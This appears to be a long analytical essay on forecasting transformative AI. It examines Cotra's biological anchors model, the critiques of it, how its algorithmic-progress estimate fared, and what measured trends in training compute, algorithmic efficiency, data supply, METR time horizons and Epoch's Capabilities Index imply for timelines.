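To turn R into a date, Cotra projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. Hardware had improved by 12 orders of magnitude in about 75 years, and she guessed that it would improve by another six over the next 80. She assumed spending on a training run would start at $1 billion and level off around 2050 at 1% of GDP, about a trillion dollars. Some critics told her this was far too much, and others that it was far too little. She had very little evidence about algorithmic progress, and she told Filan that it was probably the least well understood of the three.

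In an earlier essay, *Biological Anchors*, Alexander reported that the model's median date for transformative AI was 2052. The model gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2031 and a nearly 80% chance by 2100.

Cotra changed some inputs in the spreadsheet during the interview. If developers were willing to spend $100 billion immediately instead of $1 billion, the chance of transformative AI within five years rose from 3% to 10%. If spending doubled every year instead of every two and a half years, it reached 1% of GDP around 2035, and the chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 20% to 25%. Raising the ceiling on spending to 10% of GDP mainly changed the forecast for later decades.

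These effects are small because the requirement is so uncertain. If Cotra had spread her 90% evenly over 22 orders of magnitude, each order would hold about four percentage points. A hundredfold increase in spending covers two orders, so it would add about eight points, close to the seven she found.

What an order of magnitude is worth in years depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor g each year, crossing d orders of magnitude takes

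years = d / log₁₀ g

The seven orders between the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors take about 12 years at fourfold growth and about six years at fifteenfold growth, the rate in the first section's example. So if growth is fast, a forecaster has less to gain, in years, from finding out how long the effective horizon is. (As a share of the total wait the gain stays the same, because the wait shrinks too.)

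But growth in Cotra's model slows once spending levels off, because only cheaper hardware and better algorithms are left to drive it. If hardware becomes six orders of magnitude cheaper over 80 years, it contributes an average of 0.075 orders a year, and algorithms that halve the requirement every two or three years add 0.10 to 0.15 orders. At those rates, seven orders take 30 to 40 years, or longer if algorithmic progress reaches its ceiling first. The horizon therefore matters most to people who doubt that developers will reach the target while spending is still rising.

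Shortly after the draft appeared, two researchers exchanged results online. Both had put all their weight on the short-horizon anchor. One got a median of 2041, about ten years earlier than before. The other, who had also changed some other parameters, got 2031. So settling the horizon question could move the median by about a decade, but two people who fully agreed on it could still differ by another decade because of their other parameters.

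### The experiment Cotra wanted

When Filan asked what could change her weights within five years, Cotra named effective horizon length, which she said nobody had studied directly. Her example was the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which a good player may need an hour to solve a level and gets no score until the end. If developers had enough levels to train a system on, they could compare the compute used in training with the amount that a horizon of 30 minutes to an hour would predict. If training took much less compute than predicted, she would put more weight on the short-horizon anchor.

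Filan asked whether such a result would mean that networks were learning to reason logically instead of by trial and error. Cotra said she was "kind of agnostic" about what it would mean for their internals. She said they might be learning to reason logically, or they might be learning how to learn.

Her answer makes sense for someone who needs a number to put in the model, since the experiment would estimate h for one kind of task without anyone looking inside the network. But a forecaster would then have to assume that running a company or doing research resembles a puzzle game in the relevant way. An explanation of why the training took little compute might show which other tasks would also take little, but Cotra's experiment wouldn't provide one. She also asked for scaling laws on many more kinds of network, which would address the same problem by adding cases.

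### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that no amount of care with these numbers could produce a date. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations with people who had forecast human-level AI from biology. In his view, its arrival depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which people can graph;
- how much they know about cognition and algorithms, which is much harder to graph;
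- how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge, about which they know almost nothing.

The compute required must fall as knowledge accumulates, and eventually the rising supply will meet it. But a forecaster who can estimate only the supply can't say when that will happen. Yudkowsky thought biology didn't help estimate the requirement. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can use 20 watts. He thought comparing computation was just as bad, and that people took it seriously only because they knew so little about how brains or future AI systems use computation.

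He also anticipated the reply that Cotra's model already included better algorithms, which halved the compute needed every two to three years. He estimated that this rate implied AI had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006. If so, someone using the techniques of 2006 and 50 times as much compute should have been able to match any AI system of 2021, which he didn't believe. He argued that developers would find a different route rather than follow Cotra's with less compute.

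Finally, he noted that forecasters tend to place human-level AI about 30 years away, and that Cotra had done the same. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted strong AI around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to when Moravec had expected, but strong AI didn't follow.

Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken the purpose of the model. Cotra had estimated when developers could afford one very expensive way of building transformative AI, training a brain-sized network, without claiming that they would build it that way. By then, somebody would plausibly have used that method or a cheaper one. On this reading, the model gives a soft upper bound on how long transformative AI will take, and new paradigms would only make it arrive sooner. (Cotra herself treated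 the output as a rough central estimate, because other considerations pointed to a later date.) Karnofsky also thought Moravec had done well. In his view, anyone who expected transformative AI between 2025 and 2060 should be impressed by a 1988 forecast that was only a few decades out, when most people assumed nothing of the kind would happen.

The upper bound holds only if the compute-intensive method works. Yudkowsky thought it probably didn't. He suspected that a network with exactly GPT-3's architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3 and would behave much as GPT-4 would. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that architecture was a strong contender. Their argument about biology thus became a disagreement about s, the chance that current methods suffice, and neither had evidence from inside a network to settle it.

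The researcher Carl Shulman gave a different reason for focusing on hardware. AI progress depends on compute, human research and time, and over the field's history compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while research labour had grown by only a few. He argued that forecasters should therefore put most effort into the input that changes most. Developers also need large amounts of compute to discover and test better algorithms, so some apparent software progress comes from hardware.

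Other participants tested this claim with chess. With modern algorithms, someone could have won the 1995 computer championship while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner did. With modern hardware and the old algorithms, they could have spent over a thousand times less. So hardware seems to have mattered much more for reaching the 1995 level, but algorithms mattered more for playing as well as a 2015 program, because the old ones couldn't do that with any realistic amount of compute.

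This partly supports Yudkowsky. A forecaster can count better algorithms as extra compute, but how much extra depends on how demanding the task is, and the conversion can become almost meaningless for tasks the old algorithms couldn't do. Shulman's argument is still a reason to measure compute carefully, but it doesn't show that anyone knew the conversion rate at the level of performance transformative AI requires.

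### What held up and what didn't

By 2026 there was enough evidence to judge some of this, and Alexander thinks most of Cotra's premises have held. AI has improved largely because companies built giant data centres. Forecasters can express the gain from better algorithms as a multiple of compute, and no new paradigm has made the measurements useless. Cotra was also close on how much companies would spend and how quickly compute would get cheaper. She left out the growing length of training runs, which had a smaller effect.

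Her largest error was in algorithmic progress. According to Alexander, she estimated that a given amount of compute would become 30% more effective each year, but Epoch AI measured an increase of 200% a year. The compute requirement was therefore halving in less than eight months, rather than the two to three years her estimate implied.

Small differences in an annual rate compound into large ones over a forecast of this length. The gap between 1.3-fold and threefold progress per year is 3.6 orders of magnitude after ten years and more than seven after 20, which is as large as the whole spread between the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors.

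Davidson's model had a similar error, and Alexander draws on a report card that John Crox published for it in 2025. In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on the speed of AI research until it is transformative. In Davidson's, AI takes over research tasks gradually. Partly automated research improves chips and algorithms, and the better systems that result automate more of the research, so the growth of effective compute speeds up before research is fully automated. According to Alexander, this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox used Epoch AI's measurements instead of Davidson's estimates and got 2030.

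In Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas it grew 10.7-fold. He describes the distance in 2020 as about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant growth that takes 22 years at the lower rate and just under 12 at the higher one, giving dates of about 2042 and 2032. This is cruder than either model, but it shows how far the growth rate alone can move the answer. (The 3.6 needs some caution, because Alexander gives the same figure for the measured growth of physical compute. If it is right for both, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in orders of magnitude.)

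Events have shown that one of Cotra's inputs was badly wrong, but they have not refuted her median of 2052. Alexander considers that date implausible because most forecasters now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and he is impressed by the recalculated date of 2030 because it fits those expectations. Agreement with other current forecasts is weaker evidence than the measured growth rates, because the forecasters may share an error.

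His discussion of the anchors is less convincing. He treats METR's time horizons, which had reached several hours and were approaching a day, as ruling out the anchor with a horizon of seconds. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished system can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long a system must act in training before it learns something. If a network trained mostly to predict the next word, with feedback on every word, can do hours of work, that is evidence for a short effective horizon, and it is close to the result that Cotra told Filan would change her mind. This evidence is ambiguous because developers now also train these systems on longer tasks, so a forecaster would need to know how much compute went into each stage.

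Alexander also reports that the estimates hardly change if he removes every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. He can't tell whether this shows that averaging works or that Cotra was lucky.

The AI Futures team, another group of forecasters, uses task length as its threshold, where Cotra used compute. The team estimated how long a task an AI system must be able to complete before AI can start to improve itself in earnest. Alexander reports that its guess was between a few weeks and a few months, though the equivalent figure on METR's scale might be quite different. Using task length gives forecasters a quantity they can track with each new system, and they don't have to estimate the brain's computation or the number of training examples. They still have to guess which task length is enough and assume that success on METR's tasks carries over to real research.

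### Could anyone have caught the error in 2020?

Cotra wrote in the report that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other major component. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained leading image classifiers from several years. They found that by 2019 a network could match the best result of 2012 with about 44 times less compute, so the compute required had halved roughly every 16 months. An older survey of progress in six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

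Cotra then lowered the rate. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not yet at transformative AI, which would benefit only from whatever progress carried over from such benchmarks. Transformative AI might also require progress on several separate problems at once. Her reasons were sensible, but the adjustment moved her estimate in the wrong direction.

The published halving time of 16 months is equivalent to about 1.7-fold progress a year. Using it unchanged would have closed just under a third of the gap between 1.3-fold and threefold, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the error came from relying on image classifiers. Alexander explains that measured algorithmic progress varies by about an order of magnitude between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching an image classifier from 2012 had become easy, whereas AI developers were trying to do things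 that no system had yet done. In the chess comparison, too, software matters more as the standard rises.

Better input data would therefore probably have revealed much of the error. Someone could have repeated the retraining exercise on several generations of language models, which would have taken money and time but no new science. The resulting figure might still have been too low. In the experiment described in the first section, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew with the size of the training runs, so a cheap study on small networks would have missed part of the gain.

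Changing the spreadsheet to give the rate of algorithmic progress a wide distribution would have taken even less work. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out two years later that Cotra had treated variables such as algorithmic efficiency as fixed values, which made the model overconfident. She had tried to guard against one form of this problem. She told Filan that someone could have made much the same calculation in 1950 or 1960 and centred it on the same requirement, despite all the algorithmic progress since then. She had therefore made her distribution wide enough that a shift of ten years' progress in either direction would make little difference. But ten years of progress came to between one and one and a half orders of magnitude at her rates for most anchors, and to nearly five at the measured rate. With a wide distribution for the rate itself, the model would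 probably have put more than a 10% chance on dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely.

A reader of Alexander's retrospective suggested that a forecast of human-level AI in 2030 might have seemed too strange in 2020, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else to get a more respectable answer. The reader noted that when she moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, none of her main reasons was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander thinks the reader's explanation is unlikely, because Cotra relied on the only systematic study of modern machine learning that existed and got most of the other parameters roughly right. The explanation is hard to test, but if it were correct, better data on one input would not have been enough to fix the forecast.

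Studying internals would have been a much less direct way to find the mistake. The rate of algorithmic progress depends on what researchers will invent and how well it works at larger scales, and a complete description of GPT-3's circuits wouldn't have included that. Research on internals might have given forecasters a reason to distrust the figure from image classifiers if it had explained why the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But they could have trained both designs at several sizes and seen from the losses that the advantage grows, without knowing why.

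So the record supports better input estimates as a remedy for this particular error, but it is much weaker evidence about which kind of research would have been the better bet beforehand. Cotra's forecast depended on networks continuing to improve as developers scaled them up, and they did. If Yudkowsky had been right that the GPT architecture would soon stop improving, a perfect measurement of algorithmic progress up to 2020 would have made the forecast worse by giving Cotra more confidence in an early date. She had allowed only a 10% chance for failures of that kind, and she could not have checked that figure using any of the inputs she measured.

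## What measured trends in inputs and capabilities show

In 2020, Cotra guessed the rate of algorithmic progress, and the guess was wrong. Forecasters now have measurements, but they know how fast training compute has grown far more precisely than how fast algorithms have improved.

### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates how fast training compute is growing by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports one version of this regression, which gave 4.8-fold growth a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1 to 5.6, and accounted for 91% of the variation.

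Part of this growth can't continue for long. For 19 models with known training times, Epoch AI calculated how much compute the same chips would have supplied in exactly one year. That amount grew only 3.2-fold a year. The remaining factor of 1.5 came from longer training runs, and a developer who keeps lengthening runs will eventually be training on outdated chips with outdated methods. Once run lengths stop growing, compute should grow about 3.2-fold a year unless developers buy chips faster. With threefold algorithmic progress a year, crossing four orders of magnitude would then take about 4.1 years instead of 3.5.

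The trend line is also less certain for recent models. For its *Data on AI Models*, Epoch AI takes compute figures from publications where it can, and otherwise estimates them from the model's architecture and data, or from the hardware and the length of the run. Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have mostly not published these details. In September 2026, the largest known run on Epoch AI's list was still that of Grok 4, a model from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This figure depends on what Epoch AI knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much its developer had scaled up. If the trend had continued, a developer would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a run by mid-2026, but outsiders can't tell whether any did.

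Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time in units of electrical power, so estimates for the others are rougher. Google DeepMind's capacity could have been between one million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

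A company's total computing capacity is an imperfect guide to the size of its training runs. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, about 10% of its spending on research and development compute went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A company could therefore make its largest run several times bigger by reassigning chips it already has, or double its chips and use the new ones for other work.

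Forecasters get some advance notice of hardware growth. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known one had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which implies that capacity at the largest single site is growing a little over twofold a year. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, and each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance as it did a year before. Their computing power is therefore growing faster than chip production, which is possible only while they take a larger share of it, so forecasters have good reason to expect slower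 growth within a few years.

### What algorithmic progress measures

Compute alone doesn't determine how good a model is. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but testers didn't find it much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some suspected it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because researchers measure different things. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied the pretraining of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. When recalculated with newer data, the 95% interval for their estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. In a 2025 study, Ho and other Epoch AI researchers used scores from many benchmarks instead. Their main method gave a sixfold annual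 reduction, with intervals for different model families extending from twofold to fiftyfold, and a simpler regression gave twentyfold.

Epoch AI's newsletter post on algorithmic progress, whose author worked on both studies, describes a serious problem with the 2025 one, which assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that they don't, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used METR's time horizons to estimate a rate of about 3.5-fold a year, with an interval from twofold to 37-fold. Their estimate includes some gains from training after pretraining, but it relies on only two model families to determine how compute affects the time horizon.

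*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) measures how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. In it, Aaron Scher fixed a capability level and drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. For 2023 to 2025, he estimated that the compute required fell roughly 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Such lines often depend on a few models. In its forum discussion, someone replying to an objection accepted that some of the results depended on Grok 3 and were more like one data point. In an extreme case from the newsletter post, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, a year.

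Catch-up progress can be fast without making the best models any better. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The usual accounting leaves out the teacher's compute, so distillation looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But it doesn't let the developer of the largest model reach a capability no model has had before. Scher's figure is therefore useful for estimating how soon a second developer can copy a system. A timeline forecaster needs to know how much further better algorithms will take the largest run, which is harder to measure because there is no earlier model to compare it with.

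Estimates that agree may not confirm each other. The first section quoted three estimates of about threefold a year from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. One is based on the falling price of running open models, whereas Epoch AI's is based on training.

The size of the gain also depends on how much compute a developer uses. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured the effect. These innovations explained less than a 10-fold gain, and others in the literature explained less than another 10-fold. Together, that is less than 100-fold over 11 years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. A follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, found a similar rate of about 1.6-fold a year when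 it held data and model size fixed.

Much of the rest seems to come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales, mainly the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. If the transformer's advantage over the older design kept growing as it did in the experiment in the first section, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply that advantage by about 2.6. Even without new innovations, measured efficiency would then nearly double each year if compute grew fivefold a year, and grow about 1.5-fold a year if compute grew 2.5-fold.

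| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Compute to reach a given benchmark ability | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute to reach a given time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| MIRI | Least compute to match an existing capability | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
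| Gundlach and colleagues | Gains at 10²³ FLOP, extrapolated from small runs | 2.2× | none |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Gains at fixed data and model size | 1.6× | none |

(MIRI's range is Scher's 80% interval around an overall guess of twentyfold.)

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute algorithmic gains largely to the accumulation of many small changes rather than to a few innovations. They multiply 1.5-fold hardware improvement, 2.5-fold growth in investment and threefold algorithmic progress to get roughly tenfold growth in effective compute, and warn that the uncertainties compound. If they are right about the small changes, algorithmic progress could continue at nearly its present rate after compute growth slows, whereas it would slow too if Gundlach and colleagues are right. Gundlach's experiments are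 more direct evidence, but the largest was five orders of magnitude smaller than the scale at which the team estimates the gain.

### How much data is left

According to the newsletter post, better data explains most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Developers now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models and aim it at the tasks they care about. Data could also become a limit. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032.

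A rough calculation shows what this limit means for compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Under the scaling rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, a developer uses about 20 tokens per parameter. If D is the number of tokens, the compute is then

C ≈ 0.3 · D²

A stock of 300 trillion tokens would support 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute, about 54 times the estimate for Grok 4. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that limit two and a half years after Grok 4, around the start of 2028. The date is fairly insensitive to errors in the estimated stock. Because compute scales with the square of the text, ten times as much usable text would support a hundred times as much compute, but would postpone the limit by less than three years.

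Developers can stretch the supply of text by repeating it, and they often depart from the 20-token rule. They can also generate training material. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from its successful attempts, so it needs tasks and a way to score the attempts instead of more human writing. Genewein and colleagues think that data from a model's own interactions, in simulation or the real world, may overcome a shortage relatively smoothly.

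This makes the data limit uneven. A developer can check mathematical proofs and code automatically, millions of times a day. A business strategy may take a year to succeed or fail, and even then nobody can be sure why. So a shortage of human text might barely slow progress in mathematics while seriously slowing it in management, unless skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. A forecaster can't tell from a token count how much they will carry over. The newsletter post reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning, but spending is a poor measure of how many useful tasks they have.

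### METR's time horizon

Forecasters can skip the inputs and extrapolate capabilities directly. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure for this. METR gives models over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, it hires skilled people to do the same work and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. Each model attempts each task six times.

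METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the time a task takes people. In a simple form,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and k is how sharply success falls off with length. When t equals h, the chance is exactly half. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k), so if k is 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

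A model with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do two hours of an experienced employee's work, because METR's testers had little background on the projects, like newly hired contractors, and METR chose self-contained tasks that a computer could score. Models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

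METR's original data show the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which used more tasks and new testing software, gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period but 89 days since 2024. Some of that difference comes from the new tasks. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions widened the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by 1.3 to 1.9 doublings, although neither model had changed. METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval. A forecaster who switches from seven months to 89 days therefore relies heavily on a revision of the test.

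The measure also becomes unreliable at long time horizons. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* quotes a METR statement that gave the model a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR doubted that the upper end reflected the model's real ability but said it had too few long tasks to rule it out. A commenter noticed that the model succeeded on a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16. Longer tasks probably aren't easier, so the result suggests that the estimate depends heavily on which long tasks METR happened to have. In May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

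Forecasters most want to know what happens as the tasks AI can complete grow from a day to several months in length. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It didn't try to fit an S-shaped curve because small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. Forecasters therefore can't tell from the trend where progress might level off, or from current tests whether it has begun to.

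### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks stop being useful sooner than METR's tasks. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining benchmarks that overlap in time. Its statistical model estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Systems tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. Epoch AI set the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150.

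Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by six points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is 16 points above GPT-5's score 13 months earlier, close to the trend.

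Individual scores are imprecise. The table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with an interval from 149 to 157. That eight-point range represents about seven months of progress at the current rate. The average also doesn't show differences between fields. Astra led on mathematics with 170, but its software-engineering score of 164 was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

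No score on the index corresponds to human-level AI, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold before extrapolating. High scores also don't guarantee good work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two then leading the index, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

Forecasts based on inputs have trouble accounting for reasoning models. Epoch AI's estimate of training-compute growth stayed at about fivefold a year, but capabilities began to rise more than twice as fast after developers adopted the new kind of training used for these models. Even perfect measurements of compute up to August 2024 would not have been enough to predict this acceleration. Extending the trend in the capabilities index would also have missed it, but a forecaster tracking the index would have noticed the change soon afterwards.

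### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues built a model of what a slowdown in compute would do to METR's time horizon. They begin with two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A · C is effective compute. E is the compute used for experiments. The constant λ sets how much faster algorithms improve as E increases, and β sets how much harder algorithms are to improve as they get better.

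In this model researchers need ever more experiments to keep finding improvements at the same rate. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β. Writing g(A) for the growth rate of A, and likewise for the others, this requires

g(A) = (λ/β) · g(E)

Suppose that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, g. If a 1% increase in effective compute raises the time horizon by γ%, then

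g(Y) = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

Compute affects the time horizon both directly and through algorithmic progress, because a developer with fewer new chips trains smaller models and runs fewer experiments. If γ, λ and β stay constant, halving compute growth (g) therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

These are continuous growth rates, so halving fivefold annual growth gives the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold growth. With the paper's estimate of 0.454 for γ and a published estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, fivefold annual growth in compute makes the horizon double about every six months, close to what METR first observed. With 2.2-fold growth, the horizon doubles about once a year.

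The result depends on γ staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within those groups, or 95% after an adjustment for inefficient training. They had to infer Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores. The lines also flattened slightly for the largest models, which may mean that γ falls as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues consider the evidence consistent with their model but not decisive.

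OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, reported in September 2025, has growth slowing from about 2028. Under that projection, the model predicts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder targets are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If γ declines as the flattening suggests, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

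Newer data weaken the assumption of steady growth. If the 89-day doubling time is right, the time horizon has recently grown more than twice as fast as it did over the whole period. Under the model, compute growth must also have more than doubled, but Epoch AI's training-compute trend doesn't show that. The revised tests may exaggerate the acceleration, or reasoning training may have raised γ. If γ rose, the ratio between horizon growth and compute growth would be different today, though a compute slowdown could still matter just as much.

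The paper's other major assumption is that only compute limits algorithmic research. In a version of the model that includes human researchers, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45%, because staff numbers keep rising. But if AI systems do the research, better algorithms could provide more and better AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further without any new chips. The paper's main model rules out this software-only feedback loop.

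A simple extension shows what would change. Suppose AI systems provide all the research labour, and their supply grows in proportion to both compute and algorithmic efficiency. If α is the share of labour in research, with experiments making up the rest, then

g(A) = (λ/β) · g / (1 − α · λ/β)

The paper cites an estimate of 0.67 for α. At that value, algorithms would improve 2.6 times as fast as compute grows, on a logarithmic scale. Halving compute growth would still eventually halve the growth rate of the time horizon, but that rate would be much higher to begin with. If compute growth halved from its present fivefold rate just as AI took over research, the horizon would end up growing about a fifth faster than it does with human researchers.

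If α · λ/β reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, because algorithmic progress accelerates even if compute stays constant, and a forecast based on compute becomes useless. With α at 0.67, this happens when λ/β reaches about 1.5. The newsletter post treats research effort as the only input, which puts the threshold at 1, and says that published estimates of the returns to research fall both above and below it. Many of these estimates assume threefold algorithmic progress a year, and a tenfold rate would make them several times higher. But they are also too high because they attribute to research gains that came from larger training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* adds that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, so its author considers a software-only explosion less likely.

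Direct evidence of such a loop is still limited. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month, but this measures how much they use the agents, not what they discover with them. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Globaia describes the result as a subjective estimate for one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

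### When extrapolation works

Extending any of these trends assumes that future AI will improve at things it already does. In the Epoch AI newsletter essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that this assumption is reasonable for some tasks and badly misleading for others. If AI already does a task with at least minimal competence, past progress is often the best guide to how fast it will improve. If AI can't do the task at all, there is no useful trend to extend, and forecasters should instead ask how hard the task is in principle.

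Erdil gives several examples of people going wrong by extrapolating. In 2013 Frey and Osborne, who studied which jobs computers might take over, assumed that a programmer would have to specify rules for every contingency. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text. More recently, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. He took the tasks that language models might help with, about 20% of the total by wages, assumed 23% of those would be worth automating, and applied a modest cost saving. Erdil thinks this is a fair estimate for slightly better language models but a poor one for whatever AI exists in ten years.

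His alternative uses the human brain as proof that certain resources are enough. To match a person at any cognitive task, he argues, it would suffice to have:

- the computing power behind Cotra's lifetime anchor, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run the system and 10²⁴ FLOP to train it;
- as much data as a person encounters in a lifetime;
- a learning algorithm smaller than 100 megabytes, which an evolutionary search could find with less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

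For most tasks, developers already have everything on this list except the algorithm. Erdil spreads his uncertainty about how much compute the search for it will take evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between the total used so far and 10⁴⁵ FLOP. He puts the total so far between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ and expects it to grow a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, that growth covers three of the 15 orders of magnitude up to 10⁴⁵, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the real figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

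The endpoints matter less than one might expect. Starting from 10²⁶ gives 16% before the halving, and replacing the upper bound with 10⁴¹, Cotra's median for evolution, gives 27%. The even spread is harder to justify because it assumes that the next thousandfold increase is as likely to produce the algorithm as any later one, and nobody has much evidence for that. The estimate also measures research progress by the compute used, which Yudkowsky would presumably reject for the same reasons he rejected Cotra's anchors.

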